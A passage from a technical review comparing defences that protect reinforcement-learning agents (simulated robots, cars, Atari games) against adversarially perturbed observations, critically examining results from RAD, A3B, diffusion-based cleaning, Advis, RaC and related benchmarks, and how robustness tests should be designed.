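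RAD-PPO's extra DQN avoids this problem by estimating the lowest reward, but its errors become part of the objective. If small changes to an image can also distort the DQN's estimates, the objective may include a large loss that could never occur in the game. The DQN may also underestimate real losses, such as those from a crash, if its training data contains few crashes. Outside a simulator, the designer would need reliable estimates for dangerous states that the agent should never visit.

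The immediate reward can be misleading even when the program calculates it exactly. A walking robot earns most of its reward by moving forward, so a robot leaning slightly too far may earn as much at that step as an upright one, even if it falls a second later. RAD-PPO's good results with robots suggest that immediate losses often predict later ones, or that another part of the training provided the protection. For these tests, Belaire and colleagues built RAD into the published WocaR code, and they don't say whether they kept WocaR's smoothness penalty.

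### The objective or the way of training?

RAD-CHT is reactive and RAD-PPO is proactive, but they performed about equally well. RAD-CHT scored higher under attack in 8 of 14 comparisons. These were 6 of the 8 driving comparisons, all except those at the intersection, and 2 of the 6 robot comparisons. RAD-CHT also did well under PGD, which uses the gradients of the agent's own network, although the attackers in its training did not use those gradients.

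This suggests that the objective may matter more than whether the training generates attacks. An agent that learns to avoid states with large possible losses may be protected from many attackers, including some missing from its training. The two methods also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of regret. Belaire and colleagues could have tested that effect by training another agent against RAD-CHT's attackers to maximise ordinary reward, and by training RAD-PPO without the regret term.

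RAD-PPO has the practical advantage of training without attackers. RAD-CHT must keep the models from every level in memory, and Belaire and colleagues left it out of the Atari tests because their hardware couldn't hold them all. They also report that RAD-PPO trains on less than 40% of the 2 million frames reported for PA-ATLA in HalfCheetah. The size of this saving is unclear, because according to the appendix, 200,000 frames are enough for the simulated robots, but the released models used about 2 million.

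## Does reasoning about the true state behind the observation help?

CCER judges each action by the worst state in the neighbourhood, even if an attacker in that state would have little reason to show the current observation. In their later paper, Belaire and colleagues replace the worst case with a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible true state. Other researchers try to reconstruct the true state before the agent acts.

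### Adversarial counterfactual error

Suppose the agent observes z and holds the belief b. Its adversarial counterfactual error (ACoE) is

ACoE = V(z) − U(b).

V(z) is the agent's expected return if z is the true state and nobody attacks. U(b) is the same policy's expected return if an attacker is present and the true state follows the probabilities in b. The agent is trained to keep the difference between V(z) and U(b) small while still earning a high return without attacks.

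In a POMDP, Bayes' rule gives the exact belief. The agent starts from its previous belief, works out where its last action could have taken it, and gives more weight to states in which the attacker was likely to show the new observation. This requires the environment's transition probabilities and the attacker's strategy, and the agent knows neither. Belaire and colleagues therefore minimise a simpler quantity, cumulative ACoE (C-ACoE), with a rough belief based on the current observation:

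δ(z, b) = R(z, a) − R(b, a) + γ E δ(z′, b′).

R(b, a) is the average reward for action a over the states in the belief. CCER instead uses the lowest reward in the neighbourhood, so C-ACoE and CCER give the same loss for a step only when the belief puts all its weight on the worst neighbour. C-ACoE can be negative if the action would earn more in the neighbouring states than in the observed one.

The program subtracts C-ACoE from the advantage with a weight λ of 0.2. For a single step this amounts to maximising

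0.8 R(z, a) + 0.2 R(b, a).

Belaire and colleagues also prove how far C-ACoE can be from the real error:

|V(z) − U(b) − δ(z, b)| ≤ γKΞ / (1 − γ).

K is the largest possible value. Ξ is the largest total variation distance between the distribution of the next state if z were the true state and the distribution of the next observation under attack. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the right-hand side is up to 9900Ξ, but the error can't exceed 100, so the bound is useful only if Ξ is below about 0.01. In a simulator without randomness, two slightly different states usually lead to two different next states, and the total variation distance is then 1 however close those next states are.

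A second version of the bound, γL(ξ + ε)/(1 − γ), accounts for how close states are to each other. L measures how steeply the value can change between nearby states, and ξ measures how far apart neighbouring states can end up after one step. But L is large wherever a small shift in position separates a safe road from a drop, so the bound is weakest where attacks are most dangerous.

The agent's action affects the part of the error that C-ACoE leaves out, although Belaire and colleagues describe that part as beyond the agent's control. Like CCER, C-ACoE misses delayed losses, such as the loss to the car that takes the exit for a closed bridge.

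### Two ways to guess the true state

For each observation, the program samples ten states from the neighbourhood and weights them by one of two rules. Both use the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two sets of action probabilities,

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(a) ln(p(a) / q(a)),

which is zero when the two are identical.

Adversary-aware belief estimation (A2B) weights each neighbour s in proportion to exp(D(π(s) ‖ π(z))). An attacker gains nothing from a false observation that leaves the agent's action unchanged, so A2B gives more weight to states in which the agent would have acted differently.

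Adversary-attack-aware belief estimation (A3B) also considers what else the attacker could have shown. Let ν(s) be the most disruptive observation available in state s. A3B gives s the score

D(π(z) ‖ π(s)) / D(π(ν(s)) ‖ π(s))

and a weight proportional to the exponential of that score. If another false observation would have changed the action far more, the attacker would probably have chosen it, and s gets a low score.

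For example, a car's sensor reports an obstacle 30 metres ahead, and an attacker can shift the reading by 10 metres either way. The car brakes with probability 0.999 at a reading of 10 metres, 0.99 at 20, 0.9 at 30, 0.5 at 40 and 0.01 at 50. Otherwise it keeps its speed.

| True distance | Probability of braking | Reward for keeping speed | A2B belief | A3B belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 0.99 | 0 | 0.287 | 0.494 |
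| 30 m | 0.9 | 5 | 0.267 | 0.182 |
| 40 m | 0.5 | 6 | 0.446 | 0.324 |

For 40 metres, the divergence in A2B is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) = 0.51. For 20 metres it is 0.07, and for 30 metres it is zero. The exponentials of these divergences are 1.67, 1.07 and 1, and dividing each by their sum gives the beliefs in the table. A2B therefore assigns the highest belief to 40 metres.

A3B gives a different result. If the obstacle were really at 40 metres, showing 30 would change the action probabilities by 0.37, but showing 50 would change them by 0.64 and stop the car from braking. The score for 40 metres is therefore 0.37/0.64 = 0.58. If the obstacle were at 20 metres, 30 would be the most disruptive reading, so the score is 1. The score for 30 metres is zero. The exponentials of these scores are now 1.78, 2.72 and 1, and 20 metres becomes the most likely distance.

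Keeping speed earns 5 if the reading is true, but it averages 4.01 under the A2B belief and 2.85 under the A3B belief, so the possible losses are 0.99 and 2.15. Under CCER, the loss would be 5. If braking earns 6 at every distance, its loss is zero under all three. A3B therefore discourages keeping speed more than A2B does, but less than CCER does.

If ν(s) is the most disruptive observation, A3B's scores always lie between 0 and 1, so no neighbour can have more than about 2.7 times the weight of another. With ten neighbours, each gets between 4% and 23% of the weight, which isn't very different from a plain average. Belaire and colleagues found that sampling 2, 10 or 20 neighbours made almost no difference in HalfCheetah, which also suggests that the exact weights matter little. They attribute this result to exponential weighting, which they say favours extreme values, but A3B's narrow range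 of scores prevents that.

Like SA-Reg, neither rule considers how much reward a change of action would cost.

A3B finds ν(s) by running a 50-step PGD attack on the current policy during training. The agent doesn't have to act on the resulting observations, but they affect what it learns, so A3B is partly reactive. PGD is also one of the test attacks, so it is a seen attack for A3B. A2B doesn't simulate any attack.

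### How A2B and A3B compare with PROTECTED

Belaire and colleagues trained five policies per method, using different random seeds, and tested each policy in 50 episodes. The budget was 0.15 for MAD and 0.1 for a 10-step PGD attack. The PA-AD scores come from the same test as those given earlier for RAD-PPO. PROTECTED learns during deployment which of its policies works best, and the results include it with and without that adaptation.

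| Environment | Attack | RAD-PPO | A2B | A3B | PROTECTED, no adaptation | PROTECTED, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | None | 3473 | 3710 | 3766 | 3573 | 3652 |
| Hopper | MAD | 2783 | 3240 | 3370 | 2398 | 2512 |
| Hopper | PGD | 3110 | 3299 | 3465 | 2215 | 2221 |
| Hopper | PA-AD | 2403 | 2441 | 2580 | 2210 | 2896 |
| Walker2d | None | 4743 | 4760 | 5341 | 5019 | 6319 |
| Walker2d | MAD | 3922 | 4636 | 5025 | 3887 | 5148 |
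| Walker2d | PGD | 4136 | 4708 | 5292 | 3613 | 4720 |
| Walker2d | PA-AD | 3864 | 3997 | 4931 | 4480 | 5803 |
| HalfCheetah | None | 4426 | 5192 | 5538 | 4777 | 7095 |
| HalfCheetah | MAD | 4240 | 4855 | 4986 | 4551 | 4792 |
| HalfCheetah | PGD | 4022 | 4722 | 5110 | 3997 | 4680 |
| HalfCheetah | PA-AD | 4233 | 4393 | 4478 | 2331 | 4411 |
| Ant | None | 4780 | 5511 | 5580 | 4620 | 5769 |
| Ant | MAD | 3647 | 3824 | 4071 | 4264 | 4440 |
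| Ant | PGD | 3921 | 4102 | 4418 | 4368 | 4228 |
| Ant | PA-AD | 2756 | 2821 | 3205 | 3103 | 4312 |

A3B outperformed RAD-PPO in every row. Without an attack, its return was close to that of ordinary PPO: 9% lower in Hopper, 4% lower in HalfCheetah, about the same in Ant and 7% higher in Walker2d. These results fit the aim of being less cautious than a worst-case method, although a later attempt to use A3B did not converge.

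Simulating PGD in training seems to have helped against other attacks too. A3B, which simulates PGD, beat A2B, which simulates no attack, by 5% to 12% under PGD, 3% to 8% under MAD and 2% to 23% under PA-AD. A2B beat RAD-PPO by only 2% to 4% under PA-AD.

Belaire and colleagues' table doesn't quite support their claim that their methods beat both versions of PROTECTED under MAD and PGD everywhere except Ant. Under MAD in Walker2d, the adapted version scored 5148 and A3B 5025, though this difference is much smaller than the adapted version's standard deviation of 1416. In Ant, the claimed exception, A3B beat both versions under PGD. Under PA-AD, the adapted version won clearly in Hopper, Walker2d and Ant, and A3B led by less than 2% in HalfCheetah. Across all three attacks, A3B beat the adapted version in 7 of 12 comparisons and the unadapted one in 11.

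PROTECTED may not need hundreds of episodes to adapt. After ten episodes under PA-AD, it scored 3221 in Hopper, 5520 in Walker2d, 4522 in HalfCheetah and 4186 in Ant, beating A3B in all four. Under MAD, it beat A3B in HalfCheetah and Ant, but its score in Walker2d fell to 3410. Even ten episodes of adapting under attack would be too many for a self-driving car.

Some of these scores may contain copying errors. One table lists PROTECTED's HalfCheetah returns without adaptation as 3997 ± 285 under MAD and 2331 ± 277 under PA-AD. Another table lists the same two means and standard deviations as the Ant returns, with no attack and under MAD, for a version of PROTECTED without memory. The main results also give 4551, not 3997, for HalfCheetah under MAD. The drop to 2331 is therefore weak evidence that PROTECTED depends on adaptation.

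A3B was also fairly robust to attack budgets larger than the radius of 0.1 it used in training. When the MAD budget in HalfCheetah rose from 0.15 to 0.3, A3B's return fell by 22%, compared with 47% for PROTECTED after ten episodes of adaptation. In Hopper, A3B's return fell by 14% and PROTECTED's by 22%.

It is less clear how much of this protection comes from C-ACoE. In HalfCheetah, the return under MAD was 4897 with λ = 0.1, 4986 with λ = 0.2 and 4021 with λ = 0.5. Belaire and colleagues tested no value below 0.1, and most of their other settings come from WocaR. A run with λ = 0 would separate the effect of C-ACoE from that of the other settings.

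The Atari results raise a similar question. In Pong, the DQN version of A3B scored 20.8 under MAD and 21 under PGD, while RAD-DRN scored 14 under both. Because Pong's rewards are rare, C-ACoE should be about as uninformative there as CCER. A3B more likely improves because it chooses the action that maximizes value minus λ times C-ACoE, so it can still rely on ordinary value when C-ACoE is zero.

### Using earlier observations

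A2B and A3B don't use earlier observations, although history usually helps in a POMDP. Belaire and colleagues tried an A3B agent with an LSTM and a belief over the last two observations. In HalfCheetah and Hopper, its returns under attack differed from those of ordinary A3B by about 1%. It also needs much more computation, because ten candidates for each of two observations make 100 pairs.

Sun and Zheng (2024), in *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, use history to rule states out. Let M be the set of states the agent considers possible. After an action, the agent finds every state it could have reached from M and keeps only those in the neighbourhood of the new observation. It then applies a maximin rule,

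a = argmax min Q(m, a), with m in M.

CARRL uses nearly the same rule, but over the whole neighbourhood and only after training. Sun and Zheng apply it during training as well.

When the obstacle is reported at 30 metres, M contains 20, 30 and 40. If the car then moves 10 metres closer, the obstacle must be 10, 20 or 30 metres away. A second reading of 30 rules out 10, so M shrinks to 20 and 30. A reading of 20 leaves all three distances possible, so M does not shrink if an attacker adds the same 10 metres to every reading.

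The exact calculation is impractical for large problems, so Sun and Zheng's BP-DQN trains a recurrent network to predict 30 candidate states from past observations and actions. They tested it in a maze where the agent looks for gold and avoids a bomb. Under PGD with a budget of 0.5, BP-DQN earned 176 points. The same policy earned −71 when random neighbours replaced the predicted states, and an ordinary DQN acting on a single predicted state earned 46, so both the prediction and the maximin rule were needed. The comparison with other defences is less useful because the WocaR and RADIAL agents failed to learn the maze even without an attack.

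### Cleaning up images

For video games, Sun and Zheng use a diffusion model, which is a network trained to reverse each of the many small steps that add random noise to real examples. Their DP-DQN method applies a few reverse steps to the observed image to produce four cleaned versions, and the agent applies the maximin rule to them. DP-DQN uses only the current image, not the history.

The method exploits the fact that pixel attacks can produce frames that never occur in the real game. In Pong, for example, one white bar always has a brightness of 236 out of 255, but an attack with a budget of 15/255 spreads its pixels between 221 and 251. The diffusion model has learned from 30 recorded games what real frames look like, so it can push an attacked frame back towards a real one.

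In Pong, at the large budget of 15/255, DP-DQN scored at least 19.3 out of 21 under PGD, PA-AD and an attack that makes the best action least likely. The SA-Reg, RADIAL and WocaR agents scored between −21 and −19. At 1/255, however, those three agents had perfect scores and DP-DQN scored 19.9. Nearly all of the protection came from cleaning the image, since an ordinary DQN with the same diffusion model scored 18.8 under PA-AD at 15/255.

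DP-DQN and BP-DQN are reactive by the definition used here, because a PGD attacker perturbs the observations during training and the agent processes them before acting. DP-DQN was trained with a budget of only 1/255 and without PA-AD, yet its protection extended to a much larger budget and to an attacker that plans ahead. The PGD attack used in training targets the Q network but does not account for the diffusion model that cleans the observations. An attacker that did so might do more damage.

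Cleaning the observations slows the agent. DP-DQN processed 6.6 frames per second in Pong, compared with 502 for an SA-Reg agent. A faster version reached 93 frames per second, but Sun and Zheng chose its noise level and number of steps separately for each attack and budget in Pong, and a defender would not normally know which attack to expect.

### Cleaning up sensor readings

*DMBP* (Yang and Xu, 2024) is a similar defence for robots that learn offline, meaning only from a fixed set of recordings. Its diffusion model receives the current noisy readings, the last action and the states it reconstructed at earlier steps. It makes 50 reconstructions and averages them, and any existing policy can then act on the result. The model can also fill in readings from failed sensors.

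Because each reconstruction depends on earlier ones, mistakes can build up. Yang and Xu therefore train the model on short sequences in which it works from its own reconstructions. In Hopper, a model trained only one step at a time drifted far from the true state, while training on six-step sequences largely prevented this.

On a scale where about 100 is expert performance, one Walker2d agent scored 93 with accurate readings and 19 with random noise. DMBP raised the score under noise to 91, and it raised the score under the MAD attack from 7 to 66. But DMBP didn't always help. In one Hopper test, under an attack designed to make the agent choose low-value actions, the agent scored 67 without DMBP and 59 with it.

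These attacks were weak. For each observation, the attacker drew 20 random perturbations and picked the one that was most harmful after the model had cleaned it. This took the defence into account, but 20 random draws are unlikely to find the worst change to Walker2d's 17 readings. None of the attackers planned ahead, either.

### What counts as normal

All these methods need trustworthy data to learn what normal states look like. DMBP also assumes that the agent knows its first state exactly. *Forecasting in Offline Reinforcement Learning for Non-stationary Environments* (2025) reports that DMBP performs worse when the agent doesn't, and that users must set the number of diffusion steps by hand for each type and level of noise. *ADG* (2025) adds that DMBP can't handle errors in the training recordings.

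Sun and Zheng tested a setting where only 30 episodes of clean data are available and the agent has to learn its policy under attack, without seeing the true states. They describe the loss of performance as small. That is fair for the video game Freeway, where most scores fell by one or two points from about 30. But in the maze, BP-DQN's return at a budget of 0.5 fell from 176 to 56 under PGD and from 177 to 13 under PA-AD.

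Even clean training data doesn't help the agent recognise a false observation that looks normal. In the maze, a slightly wrong position is usually another valid position, so Sun and Zheng expect diffusion to work less well there than history. Images can have the same problem if the attacker replaces one realistic scene with another. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) defeated defences of this kind with such an attack in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*.

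## Do proactive defences keep their advantage under stronger tests?

Diffusion defences looked strong until Sun, Liu and colleagues built an attack aimed at their weak point. Any defence can look stronger than it is if the test leaves out the attack that breaks it, so testing has the same weakness as reactive training. The worst loss found in a test does not set an upper limit on W(M), the worst loss under any attacker within the budget.

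The choice of attack can reverse the conclusion of a robustness test. Li, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, trained a Hopper agent to maximise its return under the strongest attacker. Its return was 2101 without an attack, 3156 under a critic-based attack and 1001 under Robust Sarsa. Testing with only the critic-based attack would have suggested that attacks improve this agent's performance.

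Testing an agent against more attackers helps, but rare dangerous ones are easy to miss. If one attacker in a hundred can break the agent, a test with 30 randomly chosen attackers has a 74% chance of including none of the dangerous ones. With 200 attackers, the chance is 13%.

### 2328 attackers for each agent

Earlier studies typically used between 30 and 200 learned attackers per agent. In September 2026, Andam and colleagues used 2328 in the paper that introduced Advis, and again in their companion paper on RaC. They trained each attacker from scratch against the agent it would attack.

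| Attack | Settings | Runs per setting | Attackers | Processor hours per agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PA-AD | 432 | 3 | 1296 | 935 |
| SA-RL | 200 | 3 | 600 | 275 |
| Robust Sarsa | 144 | 3 | 432 | 172 |
| Total | 776 | | 2328 | 1382 |

The settings include learning rates and, for PA-AD and SA-RL, the amount of exploration. The RaC paper describes all 2328 attackers as having different settings, but the lists in its appendix give 776 combinations, each run with three random seeds.

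Andam and colleagues also trained their individual attackers for longer than some earlier tests did. Their PA-AD and SA-RL attackers learned for 2 million steps, while the PA-AD attackers that Belaire and colleagues used against RAD-PPO learned for 500 episodes, at most 500,000 steps in these environments. Andam and colleagues then ran each attacker against its agent for 1000 episodes.

The agents were also trained under equal conditions, all with PPO for 2 million steps and networks with two hidden layers of 64 units. For each method, the researchers trained agents with many settings and dropped those with poor nominal returns. They tested the rest against a small sample of attackers, dropped the agents that did poorly, ran the full test on those that remained and reported the best. Because they used the same attackers to choose and score the agents, the scores are probably a little too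 high for every method.

### Attacker settings that don't transfer

Andam and colleagues found that the strongest 5% of their PA-AD attacker settings, about 22 out of 432, overlapped little from one defence to another. They compared the defences' lists of strongest settings in pairs using the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of settings on both lists divided by the number on at least one. For example, two lists of 22 that share four settings have a similarity of 4/40, or 0.1. Finding the strongest settings once and reusing them on every agent would take less computation, but with so little overlap it could miss the strongest attacks on some agents.

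This lack of overlap can bias a comparison. If researchers tune their attackers against an older defence and reuse those settings to test their own, the new defence may score higher only because nobody tuned an attacker against it.

Chance may explain some of the mismatch. If a hundred settings do almost the same damage, small random differences decide which 22 rank highest. Repeating the search against the same agent with new seeds would show how much two lists differ by chance alone. Either way, the practical advice is to search again for every agent.

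The search needn't always cover the full grid. In a smaller experiment, Andam and colleagues attacked PA-ATLA agents with Robust Sarsa, trying 7, 14, 28 or 56 randomly chosen attack settings. No random search found a stronger attack than the full grid did, but the larger ones found attacks nearly as strong.

### Why an average over attackers is misleading

Suppose agent A earns 5000 under 98 attackers and nothing under two others, while agent B earns 4000 under all 100. A's average (4900) and median (5000) are both higher than B's. But a real attacker can pick one of the two methods that defeat A, in which case A earns nothing and B still earns 4000.

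Andam and colleagues compared five agents under 432 PA-AD attackers. The agent that ranked first by both mean and median score scored almost nothing against some attackers, while a lower-ranked agent never failed badly.

The minimum over all attackers avoids this problem, but it depends entirely on one attacker. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is less extreme. It is the average return over the worst share α of the attackers:

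CVaR_α = average of the lowest αN returns,

where N is the number of attackers. With 2328 attackers, α = 0.01 covers the worst 23 and α = 0.1 the worst 233. In the example, A's CVaR is 0 at α = 0.02 and 4000 at α = 0.1, where it ties with B. A designer who can't accept rare failures should use a small α.

However, α is a share of the researchers' list of attackers and doesn't measure how likely an attack is in practice. Adding a thousand weak attackers to the list would raise every agent's CVaR without changing the minimum.

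The scores for single attackers can also hide failures. Andam and colleagues summarise each attacker's 1000 episodes with the interquartile mean, which leaves out the lowest and highest quarters. An attack that makes a robot fall in one episode out of five would therefore barely change the score.

An agent's return without attack also matters, not only the share it keeps under attack. In Ant, Li and colleagues' robust agent lost less than 4% of its return under the worst of six attacks, but it earned only 1709 without attack, compared with 5381 for an ordinary agent. Its attack-free return was also lower in the other three environments, by between 32% in Hopper and 72% in HalfCheetah. Li and colleagues explain that training against the strongest attacker creates many mediocre policies that no small change improves, and training gets stuck at one of them. They propose weakening the attacker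 during training.

Totals per episode can mislead in the opposite direction. When Fan and colleagues attacked the undefended controller in DroneCircle, its safety cost per step rose from 0.092 at the smallest budget to 0.264 at the largest, and the share of episodes that ended early rose from 4% to 94%. The total cost per episode fell at the larger budgets because shorter flights leave less time to accumulate cost.

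### The head-to-head results

The table shows each agent's return without an attack and its lowest return against any of the 2328 attackers. The attack budgets are the usual 0.15 in HalfCheetah, 0.075 in Hopper and 0.05 in Walker2d.

| Training | HalfCheetah, no attack | HalfCheetah, worst | Hopper, no attack | Hopper, worst | Walker2d, no attack | Walker2d, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-Reg (proactive) | 4903 | 3796 | 3555 | 1129 | 6129 | 401 |
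| RADIAL (proactive) | 4054 | 4028 | 3487 | 859 | 3114 | 543 |
| WocaR (proactive) | 5666 | −89 | 3317 | 596 | 6403 | 185 |
| Advis (proactive) | 4781 | 4111 | 2600 | 1569 | 4627 | 2155 |
| ATLA (reactive) | 5401 | 343 | 3261 | 869 | 6132 | 222 |
| PA-ATLA (reactive) | 4294 | 1934 | 3106 | 615 | 5781 | 1624 |

In HalfCheetah, SA-Reg and RADIAL kept about twice as much return as PA-ATLA, the better of the two reactive agents. RADIAL lost less than 1% of its return, though its nominal return was the lowest of the six agents. WocaR had the highest nominal return and the worst result under attack.

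The older methods differ much less on Hopper. SA-Reg did best, but RADIAL and ATLA were only 10 points apart, and PA-ATLA and WocaR were 19 points apart. All five lost at least two thirds of their return.

In Walker2d the order reversed. PA-ATLA kept a return of 1624, second only to Advis and roughly three times that of RADIAL, the best of the three older proactive agents. SA-Reg, which had looked strong in earlier Walker2d tests, lost 93% of its return.

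A few dozen attackers caused SA-Reg's collapse in Walker2d. When CVaR covered the worst 47 attackers or more (α above 0.02), SA-Reg scored higher than Advis, even though its minimum was far lower. Most attackers evidently did it little harm. If it had faced only 30 attackers, as in some earlier studies, SA-Reg might well have looked like the safest agent in this environment. Its worst score has a standard deviation of 2097, so it must have scored thousands of points in some episodes even against that attacker.

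ATLA can fail even against the kind of attack it trained on, SA-RL, which did it the most damage in HalfCheetah. In Hopper, however, ATLA scored 1452 under SA-RL but only 869 under Robust Sarsa and 896 under PA-AD, as one would expect if its protection were partly specific to SA-RL.

Robust Sarsa was the most damaging attack in 10 of the 18 combinations of agent and environment, although it took only about an eighth of the computing time. SA-RL was the most damaging in seven and PA-AD in one, even though PA-AD accounted for more than half of the attackers. Testing with PA-AD alone can therefore produce the wrong ranking. In Walker2d, PA-ATLA earned 3737 under the worst PA-AD attacker and Advis earned 3620, so PA-ATLA would have ranked first if PA-AD had been the only attack. With all three attacks, Advis leads by more than 500 points.

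### Was the comparison fair to reactive training?

Equal training time put the reactive agents at a disadvantage. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues trained ATLA for 5 million steps in these three environments because the agent has to keep adapting to a changing attacker. In the new test, it trained for only 2 million. Plain ATLA's worst return in HalfCheetah fell from 2170 in 2021 to 343 in the new test, and in Walker2d it fell from 2213 to 222. The larger set of attackers must explain some of the drop, but the shorter training may also explain a good deal of it.

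In HalfCheetah, the reactive methods trained for at least as many hours as the others. Andam and colleagues report 2.5 hours for ATLA and 4.6 for PA-ATLA, compared with 2.2 for SA-Reg, 2.4 for RADIAL and 2.5 for WocaR. At the same rate, 5 million steps of ATLA would take over six hours. A comparison at equal computing time would therefore still favour SA-Reg and RADIAL over a fully trained ATLA, but it would not show which method protects an agent best.

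The researchers also rewrote every method in a new code library, advrl, and used a newer version of the simulator. The rewrite removed an error in SA-Reg's noisy search that later projects had copied. For RADIAL, they used the loss given in the paper, which differs from the one in its published code. For WocaR, they replaced the fixed budget of 0.01 for worst-case values with one that rose gradually to the test budget. They also gradually raised the budget that ATLA's agents faced, which the original version did not do. These changes make the methods easier to compare with one another, but the new scores can't be compared directly with the old ones.

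### Adding the smoothness penalty back

The researchers tested each method without the SA-Reg penalty that earlier work had often added, which for WocaR meant leaving out part of the published method. A lack of tuning doesn't explain WocaR's poor result. The researchers tried 324 combinations of settings for WocaR and 72 for SA-Reg, assuming they varied each learning rate separately.

In their companion paper, Andam and colleagues put the penalty back and ran the same 2328 attackers. These are the lowest returns:

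| Training | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA-Reg | 3796 | 1129 | 401 |
| RADIAL | 4028 | 859 | 543 |
| RADIAL with SA-Reg | 4614 | 1054 | 3977 |
| WocaR | −89 | 596 | 185 |
| WocaR with SA-Reg | 4397 | 1151 | 4444 |
| RaC-SA | 4802 | 1074 | 3866 |
| RaC-Radial | 3728 | 1487 | 4644 |
| RaC-Mono | 4670 | 1157 | 1603 |

Adding the SA-Reg penalty raised WocaR's worst return from −89 to 4397 in HalfCheetah and from 185 to 4444 in Walker2d. SA-Reg alone reached only 401 in Walker2d, so neither term protected the agent there by itself, but together they preserved 93% of its nominal return. This is consistent with the two terms having different effects.

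In Hopper, combining SA-Reg with WocaR or RADIAL gave almost no benefit over SA-Reg alone. WocaR with SA-Reg earned 22 points more than SA-Reg alone, and RADIAL with SA-Reg earned 75 fewer. Andam and colleagues report a gain of 555 points for the WocaR combination, but they compare it with WocaR alone.

The proactive combinations beat PA-ATLA by a wide margin in all three environments. But this test didn't include PA-ATLA or ATLA with the same penalty. In 2021, adding the penalty to a version of ATLA with memory nearly doubled its worst return in HalfCheetah, though it made almost no difference in Walker2d. The 2328-attacker tests favour proactive training, but settling the question would require comparing the best version of each family, with equal computing time and the same attackers.

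### The researchers' own methods

Andam and colleagues were also testing their own methods. Advis had the highest worst-case return in every environment in the first paper, and a RaC method had the highest in every environment in the second. Their test is unusually severe, and they applied it to their own agents as well, but they chose which other methods to compare and the form in which they tested each one.

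Together, the two papers weaken the case for Advis. It scores 4111 in HalfCheetah and 2155 in Walker2d, lower than RADIAL and WocaR with the penalty. Advis keeps its lead only in Hopper, where it also had the lowest nominal return of the six agents in the first table. Both papers report the same scores for SA-Reg, RADIAL and WocaR, so they don't independently confirm each other.

Advis also loses much of its lead when the attacker has a larger budget than the agent trained for. The researchers tested this with Robust Sarsa:

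| Training | Hopper, ε = 0.075 | Hopper, ε = 0.1 | Walker2d, ε = 0.05 | Walker2d, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-Reg | 1363 | 1079 | 803 | 107 |
| RADIAL | 859 | 820 | 543 | 476 |
| Advis | 1613 | 1116 | 3190 | 910 |

Advis still comes first in every column. But its lead over SA-Reg in Hopper shrinks from 250 points to 37, and in Walker2d it loses over 70% of its score when the budget doubles. When the researchers replaced PPO with another training algorithm, asynchronous advantage actor-critic (A3C), Advis still led under Robust Sarsa, but its lead over SA-Reg in Hopper was only 4 points. None of these extra tests included a reactive agent.

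No RaC method was best everywhere. RaC-SA did slightly worse than SA-Reg in Hopper, and RaC-Radial did worse than RADIAL in HalfCheetah. The tolerance η is meant to be the share of return that the designer will give up, but it predicted the actual loss of return poorly. In HalfCheetah under Robust Sarsa, RaC-Radial earned 888 with η at 10% and 4680 with η at 20%. The results in the main table use the η that worked best for each method and environment.

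### RAD and A3B remain untested

Neither paper includes the regret methods. Andam and colleagues tried adversarial counterfactual error, the objective behind A2B and A3B, but left it out because training had not converged after 2 million steps. Belaire and colleagues had reported high returns for both. The method needs two extra networks, one of which must learn the rewards of neighbouring states, so it may be sensitive to implementation details. One failed attempt shows that the original results are not easy to reproduce, but not that they were wrong.

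Neither paper tested RAD. The only later comparison that includes it appears to be in Belaire and colleagues' paper on counterfactual error. Two of that paper's three authors had also worked on RAD, and they seem to have copied the robot scores from the original RAD paper without running the agents again. For example, RAD-PPO's Hopper results are identical in both papers, including the standard deviations. Belaire and colleagues' original experiments are therefore still the main evidence for RAD, and no independent group seems to have repeated them.

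WocaR's results give some idea of how RAD-PPO might do in a harder test, because the two agents scored within about 2% of each other under PA-AD in Belaire and colleagues' tests. In Hopper, WocaR earned 2387 in those tests, while WocaR with the penalty earned 1218 against the most damaging PA-AD attacker in the new test. In HalfCheetah and Walker2d, it did slightly better in the new test. If RAD-PPO behaves similarly, its Hopper score is too high, but its other two scores may be about right. This is only a guess, because the agents, simulators and attackers all differ.

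### A stronger attacker against the smoothness penalty

Fan and colleagues, who did not invent any of the defences they tested, also found that controllers trained with the smoothness penalty had lower safety costs under attack than adversarially trained ones in every task. But their attacker had no knowledge of the controller's network. It developed perturbations against a substitute network and used them on the controller, so the penalty might only have made the controller harder to imitate.

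Fan and colleagues tested the best version of the penalty in CarCircle against an attacker with access to the controller's own gradients. The safety cost rose from 0.8 to 7.5, compared with about 100 for the undefended controller in a similar test. The penalty therefore still gave real protection against a better-informed attacker, at least for this controller and task.

The researchers also found that cautious behaviour can protect a controller. In CarRun, controllers trained with a different safe-training method drove more slowly and earned rewards of 721 to 794 without an attack, compared with 853 for the standard controller. At attack budgets up to 0.10 they had no safety cost, even when the attacker had access to their gradients. At 0.20 their safety cost was between 29 and 68, compared with 257 for the standard controller. These controllers had no defence against false observations,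 but they stayed far enough below the speed limit that a wrong action rarely broke it.

### Defences that do more harm than the attack

*RoAd-RL*, a benchmark from June 2026, tests defences that clean up the agent's observations while it is running and don't change its training. The results therefore can't show whether reactive or proactive training works better, but they are relevant to how a defence should be tested.

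The benchmark tests 192 configurations, combining six agents, four attack conditions and eight defence conditions. The agents use DQN, PPO or SAC to land a simulated spacecraft or drive on a motorway. The attack conditions are no attack, FGSM, PGD and an attack that changes only the few most influential readings. Each configuration runs for 600 episodes across five attack budgets from 0 to 0.05. The main score is the area under the curve of return against budget, divided by the same area for the agent with no attack and no defence, so a score of 1 means no loss relative to that baseline.

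Several defences did more damage than the attacks. With no defence, the DQN lander scored 0.79 under FGSM. A defence that clips unusual readings lowered this to −0.45, and one that replaces suspicious observations with earlier ones lowered it to −2.02. On the motorway, attacks hardly affected the SAC agent, but the same two defences cut its score to about 0.31 and 0.16. If a test reported only returns under attack, readers could attribute this damage to the attacker, so testers also need to run each defence without an attack.

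Averaging the last three observations worked best for the lander. Under PGD it raised the SAC agent's score from 0.59 to 0.75. On the motorway, this defence nearly halved the SAC agent's score, although the paper concludes that it performs strongly throughout.

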